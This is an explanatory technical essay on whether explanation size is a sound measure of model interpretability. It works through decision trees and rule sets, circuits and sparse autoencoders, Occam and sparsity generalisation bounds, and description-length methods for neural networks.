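# Is explanation size a sound measure of how interpretable a model is?

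## What explanation size is and what it is meant to measure

Interpretability research tries to make machine learning models understandable to people. A model here is a program, fitted to data by a training algorithm, that turns inputs into outputs, such as a loan application into a decision. Some researchers train models simple enough to read, such as short sets of rules. Others take a model that nobody can read and produce a separate explanation of it, such as a simpler stand-in, a list of the inputs that mattered most, or a map of the internal parts at work. A common way to judge either kind of result without recruiting readers is to measure explanation size, which is any count of how much an explanation contains, whether in rules, conditions, nodes, edges, active features or bits. A lower count is usually scored as better.

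The count is a proxy, an easily measured quantity used in place of one that is hard to measure, but it is less clear what that other quantity is. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that researchers use "interpretability" for several distinct ideas. The one closest to size is simulatability, which is how well a reader can work out the model's output from the explanation and an input. Readers also need the explanation to be right about the model, which can mean two things. Fidelity is how often an explanation gives the same output as the model on a stated set of inputs. Faithfulness is how well it reflects the computation the model performs, beyond matching its outputs. Suppose a bank's model refuses applicants from certain postcodes, and an explanation attributes the refusals to low income. In a city where the applicants from those postcodes are exactly the ones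 with low incomes, the explanation has perfect fidelity but poor faithfulness. The difference shows up only out of distribution, meaning on kinds of input that nobody used to fit or test the explanation, such as a rich applicant from one of those postcodes.

### One loan model, counted several ways

Take a lender whose model uses three facts about an applicant. Here it is as a decision set, an unordered collection of if-then rules:

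- If the repayment record is clean and income is above $40,000, approve.
- If the repayment record is clean and there is a guarantor, approve.
- If income is above $40,000 and there is a guarantor, approve.

An applicant whom no rule covers gets a refusal, and one who meets all three conditions satisfies every rule at once. (In a rule list, the ordered version, the reader goes down the page and stops at the first rule that applies.) The same model also has a form as a decision tree. The reader starts at the top, answers one question at a time and stops at a leaf, where the decision stands:

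- Clean repayment record?
  - Yes: income above $40,000?
    - Yes: **approve**
    - No: guarantor?
      - Yes: **approve**
      - No: **refuse**
  - No: income above $40,000?
    - Yes: guarantor?
      - Yes: **approve**
      - No: **refuse**
    - No: **refuse**

The two versions agree on all eight possible combinations of facts. Their sizes do not agree.

| Unit | Decision set | Decision tree |
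|---|---|---|
| Rules, or leaves of the tree | 3 | 6 |
| Conditions, added up over all rules or paths | 6 | 16 |
| Nodes (questions plus leaves) | n/a | 11 |
| Longest path, in questions | n/a | 3 |
| Average path per decision, in questions | n/a | 2.2 |

Even these figures depend on counting conventions. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024) treats each path from the top of a tree to a leaf as one rule, which gives the tree 16 conditions. But half of its paths end in a refusal, and the decision set omits refusals. Without those paths, the tree has three rules and eight conditions, two more than the decision set. The two extra conditions ("record not clean" and "income not above $40,000") only direct the reader to the right branch. *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets* (2021) also counts each rule's conclusion, which gives the decision set a size of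 nine.

The average path length depends on who applies. It is 2.2 questions if 80 of 100 applicants give the same answer to the first two questions and so need no third. If 60 of the next 100 need the third question, the average for that group is 2.6, even though the tree is the same.

The model can also be written as a single rule: approve anyone who meets at least two of the three conditions. Whether it has one rule or three depends on whether the language of rules includes "at least two of". The choice of language also affects the size of decision trees. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (Upadhya and Cohen, 2025) allows each node of a tree to hold a curve over one feature instead of a single threshold. On a toy dataset, an ordinary tree needs six splits and a depth of four, while a tree with curves needs two nodes and a depth of two. The paper also proves that for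 any number *B*, there is a function for which the ordinary tree needs at least *B* more decision nodes. So a count of nodes can compare two trees only if their nodes are of the same kind.

The reader's vocabulary also matters. A cognitive chunk is a newly defined concept that the reader must hold in mind. "Clean repayment record" is one, if the bank defines it as no missed payment in two years and no default in five. Using the name keeps the decision set at six conditions, instead of the eight it would have with the definition written out at each use, but the reader must then remember the definition. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items in working memory, and point out in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* that an item can be a whole chunk. For example, a reader who recognizes the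 agencies CIA, FBI and NSA can remember CIAFBINSA as three items instead of nine letters.

### Neural networks, features and bits

A neural network computes its output through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies numbers from earlier units by weights, adds the results, and applies a simple function to the sum. The resulting number is the unit's activation on that input. Large language models have billions of weights, so listing them all doesn't explain how the model works. Researchers are therefore interested in sparsity, which means having few nonzero entries. L0 is the number of nonzero entries in either the weights or the activations.

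A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that reproduces the network's behaviour on a task when researchers ablate the other parts. Ablating a part means replacing its activation with zero (zero ablation), its average (mean ablation) or its value on another input (resampling). The circuit's nodes are the units it keeps, and its edges are the nonzero connections between them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) use the number of edges as their main score. In one of their examples, a model trained on Python code needs a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

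A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of features from a dictionary. The dictionary may hold many thousands of features, but only a few are active on any one input. The usual measure of explanation size is the number of active features, called the L0 of the feature activations. This count normally excludes the dictionary itself, which a reader also needs.

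Description length is the number of bits needed to write something down in a fixed code. It is attractive because it measures everything in the same unit. It can differ between networks with the same L0. In a network of a million weights, of which 1,000 are nonzero, the address of each nonzero weight takes about 20 bits, so the addresses alone take about 20,000 bits. In a network a thousand times larger with 1,000 nonzero weights, L0 is the same but each address takes about 30 bits. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) proposes the shortest description length as a measure of how compact an algorithm is for a person. That length still depends on the choice of code, however, and a code with a symbol for "at least two of" will shorten the description of the loan model above.

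DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, keeps an online catalogue of size measures. With circuits and sparse autoencoders added, the main ones are these:

| Kind of explanation | What researchers count |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | Depth, nodes, leaves, average path |
| Decision set or rule list | Rules, conditions per rule, total conditions |
| Importance scores for input features | Features above a threshold, or how evenly the scores spread |
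| Examples | Number of examples |
| Text | Words or sentences |
| Circuit | Nodes, edges |
| Sparse autoencoder | Features active per input |
| Any kind | File size in bytes, description length in bits |

Researchers have no agreed way to convert between the size measures in different rows. *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) attempts a conversion between the nodes of a tree and the connections of a neural network, but answering a question about income at a node is hardly the same work as multiplying two decimals at a connection. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) had already asked, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few typical examples.

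### Why size became the usual score

The first reason for using size is that it avoids experiments with people, which, as Doshi-Velez and Kim observe, take time, money and ethical approval. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) sorted the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups, and size has the third most references, with 51. They class it among the metrics that need only the explanation and the raw input, so nobody has to run the model. But a score computed without the model cannot show that an explanation is wrong about the model. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) gives an example from aerial images. When forest fills the picture, an accurate explanation spreads over all of it and gets a poor sparsity score, while "a compact but misleading attribution" gets a better one.

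Size also fits into a training objective. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write the objective for a decision tree as

average loss + *C* × number of leaves,

where the loss measures errors on the training data and the user picks *C*, the price of a leaf. The payoff can be real. On a standard benchmark called Monk 2, an older method that never revisits a bad split produced a tree with 16 leaves and 69% accuracy on test data. A method that optimises the whole objective found one with 9 leaves and 73%. Size can even enter the training of a neural network. *Beyond Sparsity* (2017) fits a decision tree to the network's outputs during training and penalises the network by the tree's average path.

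Intuition also links size to interpretability. Lage and colleagues remark that, under any reasonable notion of interpretability, it is hard to imagine a tree of 5,000 nodes being as interpretable as a tree of five. They add that it is unclear whether fewer nodes or shorter average paths matter more. A large tree can still have short paths, since a balanced one with about 5,000 nodes takes at most 12 questions per decision. A reader could check a single decision in a minute and still have no idea what the tree does in general.

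Recent papers still measure explanation size. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of models that read documents, includes metrics that give better scores to explanations with fewer features. *Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) criticises the usual tree algorithms for penalising the number of leaves while ignoring the tree's shape. It studies trees for urgent cases, which place high-risk leaves near the top, and reports "decision sparsity", the expected number of questions per decision. On a dataset about mushrooms, these trees reach a decision on a positive case after 2.51 questions on average, compared with 3.63 for a rival method that penalises leaves, but their error rate is 3.0% compared with 0.7%. None of the metrics the paper lists involves a reader, so whether saving about one question is worth the added errors is a matter of judgement.

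### Early objections

Lipton argues that rule systems, linear models and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, since an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree can be less transparent than a comparatively compact neural network. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) gives an extreme case, counting a network with a single unit as simulatable but not a rule system with too many rules. Lipton's objection is to judging a model by its family, and the argument relies on size to make that objection. But Lipton also observes that a tree's total size can grow much faster than the length of the path through it, which is a problem for using size as a measure. Simulatability may then come in two kinds, one for the whole model and one for a single prediction, and no single count measures both.

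Alex Freitas, in a 2014 survey of comprehensible classifiers, objected to using size as the only criterion. Rudin and colleagues attribute to Freitas, and to an earlier paper by Tapio Elomaa, the view that people naturally resist explanations that look too simple for something complicated. For loans, Rudin and colleagues suggest that combining several small models, for factors such as credit length and default history, into a larger one may work better than using the sparsest model available. They keep sparsity as one component of interpretability for data in tables but drop it for photographs, since using only a few pixels would not make an image classifier interpretable.

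In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) argue that size measures a model's syntax but not its meaning. Their example is a model that predicts rising temperatures on odd-numbered days and falling temperatures on even-numbered ones. It is tiny and anyone can apply it, but it conflicts with what people know about weather. They also cite Michael Pazzani's observation (2000) that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible. According to Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2014), most algorithms search by model size anyway because comprehensibility is ill-defined.

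### What a sound measure would have to do

These points don't show that size is useless, but they do show that "sound" needs a definition. The simplest possible explanation of the loan model, "always approve", helps to define it. It has one rule and no conditions, so no explanation of the model can be smaller. If the model approves 90 of 100 applicants, "always approve" has a seemingly good fidelity of 90%, but it is wrong about all 10 refusals. If a downturn comes and the model approves only 50 of the next 100, the explanation's fidelity falls to 50% while its size stays the same.

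Comparing explanations by size therefore tells us little unless they have the same fidelity. The size of the decision set with three rules and six conditions is informative because no smaller set matches the loan model on all eight combinations. Gao and colleagues likewise look for the smallest circuit that reaches a set level of performance on a task. When the explanation is itself the model, as with a decision tree that a bank uses, fidelity is perfect by construction, so accuracy has to stay fixed instead. For example, when Babbar and colleagues set their penalty on branching high enough to force rule lists, the lowest decision sparsity in their comparison was 0.47 questions per positive case, on Monk 2, but those models missed 94% of the positive cases. An average below one is possible only if some of the trees contain no question at all.

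A sound measure of interpretability, then, should meet four conditions:

1. It tracks what readers can do with the explanation, such as predict the model's output or spot its mistakes.
2. It tracks whether the explanation still matches the model on new inputs.
3. It does not improve when someone drops important behaviour from the explanation.
4. It survives optimisation, so that a good score still means the same thing after a training procedure has pursued it.

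Most defenders of size have the first condition in mind. Doshi-Velez and Kim hold that a proxy is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated it. The second and third conditions are separate, because an explanation can match the model on 99.9% of new inputs and still omit the one case in a thousand that causes harm.

The fourth matters because, as Doshi-Velez and Kim also note, a formal proxy turns interpretability into an optimisation problem. In the loan example, a small penalty on leaves is enough to change which tree scores better. Suppose we use the objective above to fit a tree to the model's decisions on the first 100 applicants. The full tree makes no errors and has six leaves, so its total is 6*C*, where *C* is the penalty per leaf. "Always approve" makes ten errors in 100 and has one leaf, so its total is 0.10 + *C*. "Always approve" therefore has the better score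 whenever *C* exceeds 0.02.

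## Mathematical arguments that shorter hypotheses generalise

One defence of explanation size rests on mathematical theorems rather than on claims about readers. The theorems show that a short hypothesis that fits the data so far is likely to fit new data too. A hypothesis is any rule that turns inputs into outputs, and it generalises if it rarely errs on inputs that weren't used to choose it. If the theorems also covered explanations, a small explanation of a model would be a more reliable guide than a large one to how the model behaves on new inputs.

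### The Occam bound

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. *Occam's Razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1987) gave this advice a mathematical form. The argument below assumes a fixed code that writes each hypothesis as a string of bits, *m* samples drawn independently from one source, and a hypothesis that gets every sample right.

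1. Take one hypothesis that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. It gets a random sample right with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets all *m* right with probability below (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*).
2. Many bad hypotheses exist, and any of them might fit by luck. The chance that at least one does is no more than the sum of their separate chances. To keep that sum below a small number δ, allow each hypothesis of *b* bits a chance of δ × 2^(−*b*).
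3. These allowances add up to at most δ, as long as no codeword is the beginning of another. In any such code the numbers 2^(−*b*) sum to at most 1.
4. Set e^(−ε*m*) equal to δ × 2^(−*b*) and solve for ε.

The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis that fits all the samples satisfies

error ≤ (*b* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *m*.

With 1,000 samples and δ = 0.05, a 20-bit hypothesis that fits every sample has an error of at most about 1.7%, and a 200-bit one at most about 14.2%. A list of memorised answers needs about one bit per sample, so its bound is about 70%, which is worse than the 50% error expected from coin flips. A 200-bit hypothesis may still be exactly right, but fitting every sample is weaker evidence of that than it would be for a shorter hypothesis.

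The guarantee depends on the hypothesis's length relative to the amount of data. Blumer and colleagues proved their theorem for what they called Occam algorithms, which need not find the shortest hypothesis. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025) defines these as algorithms that run in a reasonable time and return a hypothesis that fits the samples and has at most ℓ^*c* × *m*^α bits, where ℓ is the length of the true rule, *m* is the number of samples, *c* is at least 1 and α is below 1. If ℓ is 20, *c* is 1 and α is one half, then with 1,000 samples the algorithm may return 632 bits, and the bound on the error is a useless 44%. With 100,000 samples it may return a hypothesis ten times longer, at 6,325 bits, and the bound still falls to 4.4%.

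The slack in the definition is useful because, for some kinds of hypothesis, finding the shortest one that fits is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. For example, finding a decision set of *k* rules that fits a sample is NP-hard in general. But Keinath-Esmail and Louis point out that an algorithm can quickly find a formula that fits if it may use a richer form, a list of requirements that each offer up to *k* alternatives.

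Jorma Rissanen's principle of minimum description length (1978) extends the idea to hypotheses that make mistakes. It selects the hypothesis that minimises the bits needed to describe the hypothesis plus the bits needed to describe the data given the hypothesis. With 1,000 samples, identifying one exception takes about 10 bits. A 20-bit rule with 10 exceptions therefore takes about 120 bits in total and is selected over a 200-bit rule with none. With 30 exceptions, the shorter rule would take about 320 bits, and the 200-bit rule would be selected instead. The principle thus determines the penalty for each error, whereas the tree objective in the previous section left the penalty for each leaf to the user.

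Both ideas guard against overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in the sample. The derivation above includes no assumptions about how people understand a hypothesis. Fürnkranz and colleagues accept that rule learners need a bias towards short rules to avoid overfitting, but deny that the bias makes the rules easier to interpret.

### Domingos's objection

The proof uses length only through the numbers 2^(−*b*), and any other numbers that sum to at most 1 would work as well. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos objected in 1999 that the bound therefore rewards committing in advance to a small class of hypotheses, rather than simplicity. The hypotheses in that class can be arbitrarily complicated, because the members of any small class can have short codes.

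Cosma Shalizi (2010) gives an extreme example in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*. He numbers all possible programs in order and allows only those whose number is *p*^(*p*^*p*) for a prime *p* no larger than the number of samples. The third program, for *p* = 5, has a 2,185-digit number, so it is more than 7,000 bits long, and the later ones are far longer. But there are only 168 primes below 1,000, so a code for this class needs only 8 bits per program. If one of these programs fits 1,000 samples, its error is at most about 0.8% with 95% confidence, a better guarantee than the 20-bit hypothesis gets.

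Researchers have to choose the code for hypotheses before they see the data. Otherwise, they could find a hypothesis that fits, give it a one-bit code, and get a bound of 0.4% whatever the hypothesis was. The same risk arises with explanations, because people who study a model often invent terms as they go. If a new term for a pattern in the model shortens the explanation, the explanation's length should include the bits needed to define that term.

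Defenders of Occam algorithms reply that a small class is useless unless it contains the truth or something close to it. Nobody has a reason to expect the truth among Shalizi's programs. Someone who knows nothing about the target can start with short hypotheses and allow longer ones until something fits, and this search will eventually reach the truth, however long the true hypothesis is. Keinath-Esmail and Louis consider this a good practical reason to search in order of length, but not a reason to think short hypotheses are true. They quote the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who wrote in 1978 that "[n]o logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility".

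Keinath-Esmail and Louis also reject a more ambitious version of the objection. In *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, Daniel Herrmann attributes the guarantee to restricting the hypotheses, together with an unstated assumption that some hypothesis in the restricted set will be close enough to the truth. Herrmann went on to propose an "Anti-Occam" algorithm that considers only the most complex hypotheses. Keinath-Esmail and Louis answer that this often makes no sense, because the same hypothesis can be written in longer and longer ways, so there is no longest one.

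In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026) accepts that the guarantee applies to classes of hypotheses and builds a defence of Occam's razor on that. Sterkenburg measures the simplicity of a class by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. A class with VC dimension 3 contains, for some three inputs, a hypothesis for each of the eight ways to label them. This measure can differ sharply from a count of parts. Curves of the form sin(α*x*) have a single adjustable number, α, but their VC dimension is infinite, because there are sets of points of every size that these curves can label in every possible way. A class of only a few curves has a small VC dimension, even if the curves are very wiggly.

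Sterkenburg prefers simple classes because only classes with a finite VC dimension guarantee that performance on the samples indicates performance on new data. A learner can also use a series of classes, such as trees with up to 2 leaves, then up to 3, with a penalty for using a richer one. Sterkenburg's penalty is larger for classes with a higher VC dimension and smaller for classes that the learner gave more weight in advance. This is the best justification on offer for penalising leaves, but it applies to the number of leaves only as a way to identify a class of trees. It gives no reason to think that a particular tree with 5 leaves is simpler in itself than one with 50.

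Simpler hypotheses might still be more accurate in practice. Esmeir and Markovitch, in *Occam's Razor Just Got Sharper*, sampled decision trees that fit the training data in many real-world domains and report convincing evidence in favour of the smaller ones. Their result applies to the kinds of data people collect and the tests that decision trees apply to them. It cannot be a general law, because a preference for short hypotheses predicts no better than chance when averaged over every possible target.

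### Code length depends on the language

The choice of code matters even if everyone agrees to prefer short hypotheses. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) includes the standard proof that changing the programming language alters this length by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages. That constant hardly matters for a program of a billion bits, but it can exceed the length of an explanation that people might read. With a translator of 200 bits, a hypothesis of 20 bits in one language could need 220 in another, and its error bound for 1,000 samples would rise from 1.7% to 15.5%.

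The philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised the problem in 1946. In the version that Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) give in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, "grue" means green until January 1, 2030, and blue thereafter, while "bleen" means blue until that date and green thereafter. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the hypotheses "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" disagree about every emerald from 2030 on. "Emeralds are green" looks simpler to English speakers because they need a date to define "grue". People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would rank the hypotheses the other way, because they would have to define "green" as grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter.

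Parity shows how large the gap can be. The parity rule outputs "yes" if an odd number of its *n* yes-or-no inputs are "yes". Flipping any one input flips the output, so a decision tree must check every input on every path, which takes 2^*n* leaves, or 1,048,576 for 20 inputs. The rule takes only one sentence in English. A researcher would therefore score the same function as very complex by counting leaves and as trivial by counting words. The loan model's "at least two of" was a small case of this.

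### Sparse hypotheses and new kinds of input

The Occam bound assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the samples. This is a serious restriction, because people often want an explanation precisely for inputs of a new kind. Aaronson and colleagues prove a theorem that relaxes it, with a different notion of size. They call a hypothesis *k*-sparse if it depends on at most *k* of the *n* features in the input. Suppose the truth is *k*-sparse. Then with about

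(*d* + *k* log *n*) / ε

samples, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors, it is very likely that every *k*-sparse hypothesis that fits them all has an error of at most ε. Here *d* is the VC dimension of the rules allowed on any *k* features. The term *k* log *n* is the price of not knowing which features matter, and it is roughly the cost of writing down their names. It rises slowly. For three features out of 1,000 it is about 21, and for three out of a million about 41.

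The new part of the theorem is that the same guarantee holds for inputs from a different source, provided the features used by the truth and the hypothesis together have the same joint distribution in both sources. All other features may change in any way. Whether the hypothesis and the truth disagree on an input depends only on the features they use, so if the joint distribution of those features is unchanged, the frequency of disagreement is too.

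A small example shows why the hypothesis's own features have to be included. Suppose the true function is *x*₁ and a rival hypothesis is "*x*₁ XOR *x*₂", which outputs 1 if exactly one of the two features is 1. In training, *x*₂ is always 0.

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Truth: *x*₁ | Rival: *x*₁ XOR *x*₂ | Seen in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
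| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

The rival fits every training sample. But if *x*₂ is always 1 in later use, the rival is always wrong, even though the distribution of *x*₁, the only feature that determines the truth, has not changed. Choosing the sparser hypothesis would have given the right one, which uses one feature instead of two.

The same argument favours "green" over "grue" if the features are the time and whether the stone is an emerald or a sapphire, because the green hypothesis uses only the kind of stone and the grue hypothesis uses both features. But this depends on the list of features. If the data came instead with a feature that meant "emerald" before 2030 and "sapphire" after it, grue would be sparser. Aaronson and colleagues assume that experience comes divided into distinguished features, such as the channels of sight and hearing. For data without a natural division, they prove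 a version that counts directions in the space of inputs instead of single features, so rotating the axes makes no difference. This version needs more samples, because the bound grows in proportion to *n* instead of its logarithm. It also doesn't cover changes like the one from green to grue, which are not rotations.

Aaronson and colleagues also tried the idea on census data from 2024. They trained models to predict whether a Californian earns more than $50,000, then tested them on Texans. A penalty controlled how many of 711 columns each model used. On Californians held out from training, accuracy rose from 82.5% with 8 columns to about 87.7% with 300 or more. On Texans, it peaked at 86.8% with about 100 columns and fell to 77.3% with about 700. The sparsest model was not the most accurate in either state, but the densest models lost the most accuracy between California and Texas. Aaronson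 and colleagues treat this as an illustration, because they could not check the theorem's condition without knowing which features the true rule depends on.

### When the target is a model

All these theorems concern hypotheses about data, whereas an explanation has to match a model. In one respect, they are easy to adapt. The model's recorded outputs on *m* inputs replace the true labels, and we look for an explanation that reproduces them. The error in the Occam bound then becomes the fraction of inputs on which the explanation and the model disagree. For example, a 200-bit decision set that matches all 1,000 recorded outputs has, with 95% confidence, a fidelity of at least 85.8% on further inputs from the same source. This holds regardless of how complicated the model is or how good its decisions are.

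Model outputs are usually easy to generate, though, which removes most of the reason to care about length. A researcher can finish the explanation first and then test it on 1,000 fresh inputs. This tests only one hypothesis, so δ doesn't have to be divided among many. If the explanation matches all 1,000 outputs, its error is at most ln(1/δ)/*m*, or 0.3%, whether the explanation is 20 bits long or 20,000. Sterkenburg makes the general point that an independent test set gives a tight bound for a single fixed hypothesis.

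The same is true when the match is imperfect. A standard version of the bound then adds a margin of √((*b* ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2*m*)) to the error on the samples. With 1,000 samples, the margin is about 9 percentage points for a 20-bit explanation and 27 for a 200-bit one. On a fresh test set of the same size, it is about 4 points whatever the explanation's length. The Occam bound is therefore a reason to prefer small explanations mainly where outputs are scarce, or where researchers have used all of them to fit the explanation.

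A fresh test set does not help with new kinds of input, and the theorem on sparsity is of limited help because it requires a match on every feature that the target uses. A neural network may use all its input features, in which case none of them can change freely and the theorem covers only the case of no change. Suppose the example is reversed, so that the model computes *x*₁ XOR *x*₂ and the explanation is "the output is *x*₁". While *x*₂ is 0, this explanation has perfect fidelity and is as sparse as possible, so the preference for sparsity that found the right answer in the original example now selects the wrong one. When *x*₂ becomes 1, the explanation's fidelity falls to zero. A user who monitors only *x*₁ will see nothing unusual, because the explanation omits the feature that changed.

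Aaronson and colleagues have a version of the theorem for targets that are not sparse, but it does not show that the explanation generalises. Its error bound includes the smallest sum of training and test error that any *k*-sparse hypothesis can achieve. If *x*₁ is 1 half the time and the explanation may use only one feature, that sum is 100%, so the bound is vacuous.

An explanation of a model is easier to test today than a claim about emeralds in 2031, because anyone with access to the model can choose its inputs. A single query with *x*₂ set to 1 exposes the bad explanation. Knowing what to vary is difficult, though, since *n* yes-or-no features allow 2^*n* combinations. Later sections cover such tests, as well as attempts to apply description length to a network's internal computation, about which matching outputs provide little evidence.

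A short explanation that matches the model everywhere may also not exist. Rao proves that if an explanation has a lower Kolmogorov complexity than the model, the two must differ on at least one input. If they agreed everywhere, they would be the same function and so have the same complexity. This result is close to a restatement of the definition, and it doesn't limit how rare or harmless the differences are. Rao also argues that the average error of such an explanation must be above zero. That fails when some inputs never occur. For example, the explanation "*x*₁" has zero average error if *x*₂ is always 0.

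For random functions the limit is much more severe. Rao's proof shows that if a function is chosen at random from all those that take *n* bits and output one, then with high probability every explanation of up to about 0.18 × 2^*n* bits is wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. For 20 input bits, this means no explanation shorter than about 189,000 bits is right on more than roughly three quarters of inputs. Rao's theorem is stated for explanations of up to nearly 2^*n* bits, but that range is too wide, because an explanation that lists 90% of the outputs and answers 0 for the rest would be wrong on only about 5% of inputs.

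Trained networks are not random functions, and a network with a billion weights might compute something with a short program, such as parity. Keinath-Esmail and Louis cite Mingard and colleagues (2024), who found that neural networks have a strong bias towards simple functions and do badly on the great majority of Boolean functions, which are complex. This gives some reason to hope that good short explanations exist, but no general method can determine how short they can be for a particular network, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. If a search for a short explanation fails, the function may be complex, or the researcher may have searched in the wrong language.

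## Description length, proof length and minimality for neural networks

The length of a description in a fixed code is easy to measure, even when nobody can find the shortest description. Several groups have proposed using such lengths instead of counting features or edges. Some use descriptions of a network's activations, some use descriptions of its weights, and others use descriptions of the evidence that it performs well.

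### Bits to transmit the activations

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) treats a sparse autoencoder as a code for sending a model's activations to a receiver. The sender transmits the dictionary of features once, then lists the active features and their strengths for each input. The receiver adds up those features at those strengths to approximate the activations. The description length is the total number of bits sent, and the paper considers the best autoencoder to be the one with the shortest description length among those whose error stays below a set tolerance.

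With enough data, the cost of the dictionary per input becomes negligible. What remains is at most about

L0 × (*B* + log₂ *D*) bits per input,

where L0 is the number of active features, *D* is the number of features in the dictionary and *B* is the number of bits for each feature's strength. The term log₂ *D* is the cost of naming one feature out of *D*, and L0 alone ignores it. A larger dictionary usually allows a lower L0 at the same accuracy, so someone who minimises only L0 will keep enlarging the dictionary until every input has its own entry.

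Ayonrinde and colleagues compare three codes for one layer of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The layer has 768 activations for each token (a word or piece of a word), and *B* is 7 bits.

| Code | Active entries | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 768 | None | 5,376 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One entry for each possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257^128 | 2,006 |

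The paper reports 13,993 bits for the last code, but its formula gives 7 + 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 2,006. The autoencoder has the shortest description either way, but the comparison favors it because its reconstruction captures only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two codes are exact.

The figures also leave out the dictionaries. At 7 bits per number, the autoencoder's dictionary takes about 134 million bits, so including it makes the total description shorter than the raw activations only after about 34,000 tokens. Nobody could write down the dictionary in the last row. Less extreme dictionaries can also make L0 misleading. If a dictionary of a million features improved L0 from 65 to 55, the description would still grow from 1,405 to 1,481 bits.

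L0 and description length also give different results for feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. Suppose features A and B are each active on 10% of inputs, independently of each other. An autoencoder could instead learn three features that never overlap: "A without B", "B without A" and "both". This lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19, because an input with both now needs one feature instead of two, but it lengthens the description from 0.94 to 0.95 bits per input. If A and B occur together on 8% of inputs, splitting shortens the description to 0.69 bits, so the extra feature is worth having. Splitting improves L0 in both cases.

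Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders of various widths on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and compared the ones that had equal reconstruction error. The autoencoder with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes, which several digits can share. The features of denser autoencoders looked like small fragments of digits, and those of sparser ones looked like whole digits from the dataset. The case for calling the strokes more interpretable comes from looking at pictures of the features, and the paper reports no test of what readers could do with them.

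A short code can also be unreadable, as a compressed file is in a text editor. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement, "independent additivity", meaning that a reader should be able to understand each feature separately and combine the results to understand them all together. Description length does not measure this, nor does it include the words a reader would need to learn what each feature stands for.

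### Bits to describe the weights in use

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, apply description length to a network's weights instead of its activations. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, looks for *C* components that add up to the network's weights, such that any one input needs only a few of them. A component may spread over many neurons and several layers. For each input, the quantity to minimise is

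the sum, over the components in use, of (*α* × rank + log₂ *C*).

The term log₂ *C* is again the number of bits needed to name a component. A rank-one matrix is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, and a component's rank is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. The term *α* is the number of bits counted for each of those matrices.

The formula determines when to treat two pieces as one mechanism. With 1,024 components and an *α* of 8, two separate pieces take 36 bits to describe when both are active on an input and 18 when only one is. A merged component takes 26 bits in either case. Merging therefore shortens the average description if both pieces are active on more than 44% of the inputs that activate at least one. With an *α* of 2, the threshold falls to 17%. With an *α* of zero, everything merges into one component, which is the original network. Braun and colleagues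 describe *α* as setting the resolution of the decomposition, so the user still decides how finely to divide the network.

Training cannot minimise this formula directly, because counts and ranks change in jumps. Braun and colleagues instead use smooth substitutes and fix the average number of components used per input. On three toy networks with known mechanisms, their method recovered those mechanisms with small errors, but the result depended on the average they chose. On a network that computes many simple functions at once, allowing 1.28 components per input spread some functions over several components. Allowing only one produced more components that each combined two functions.

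Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, report a later version of the method that scales better to larger networks and is less sensitive to its settings. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that this version uses only rank-one pieces and learns a function that predicts which pieces each input needs. The same paper describes a rival method that reconstructs the network's gradients on individual examples instead of its weights.

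*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses the newest version to decompose the 24 internal weight matrices of a language model with 67 million parameters. It found about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average token needs 205. But when the model ran with only the pieces marked as needed, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The short description therefore leaves out much of what the model learned in the remaining 88%.

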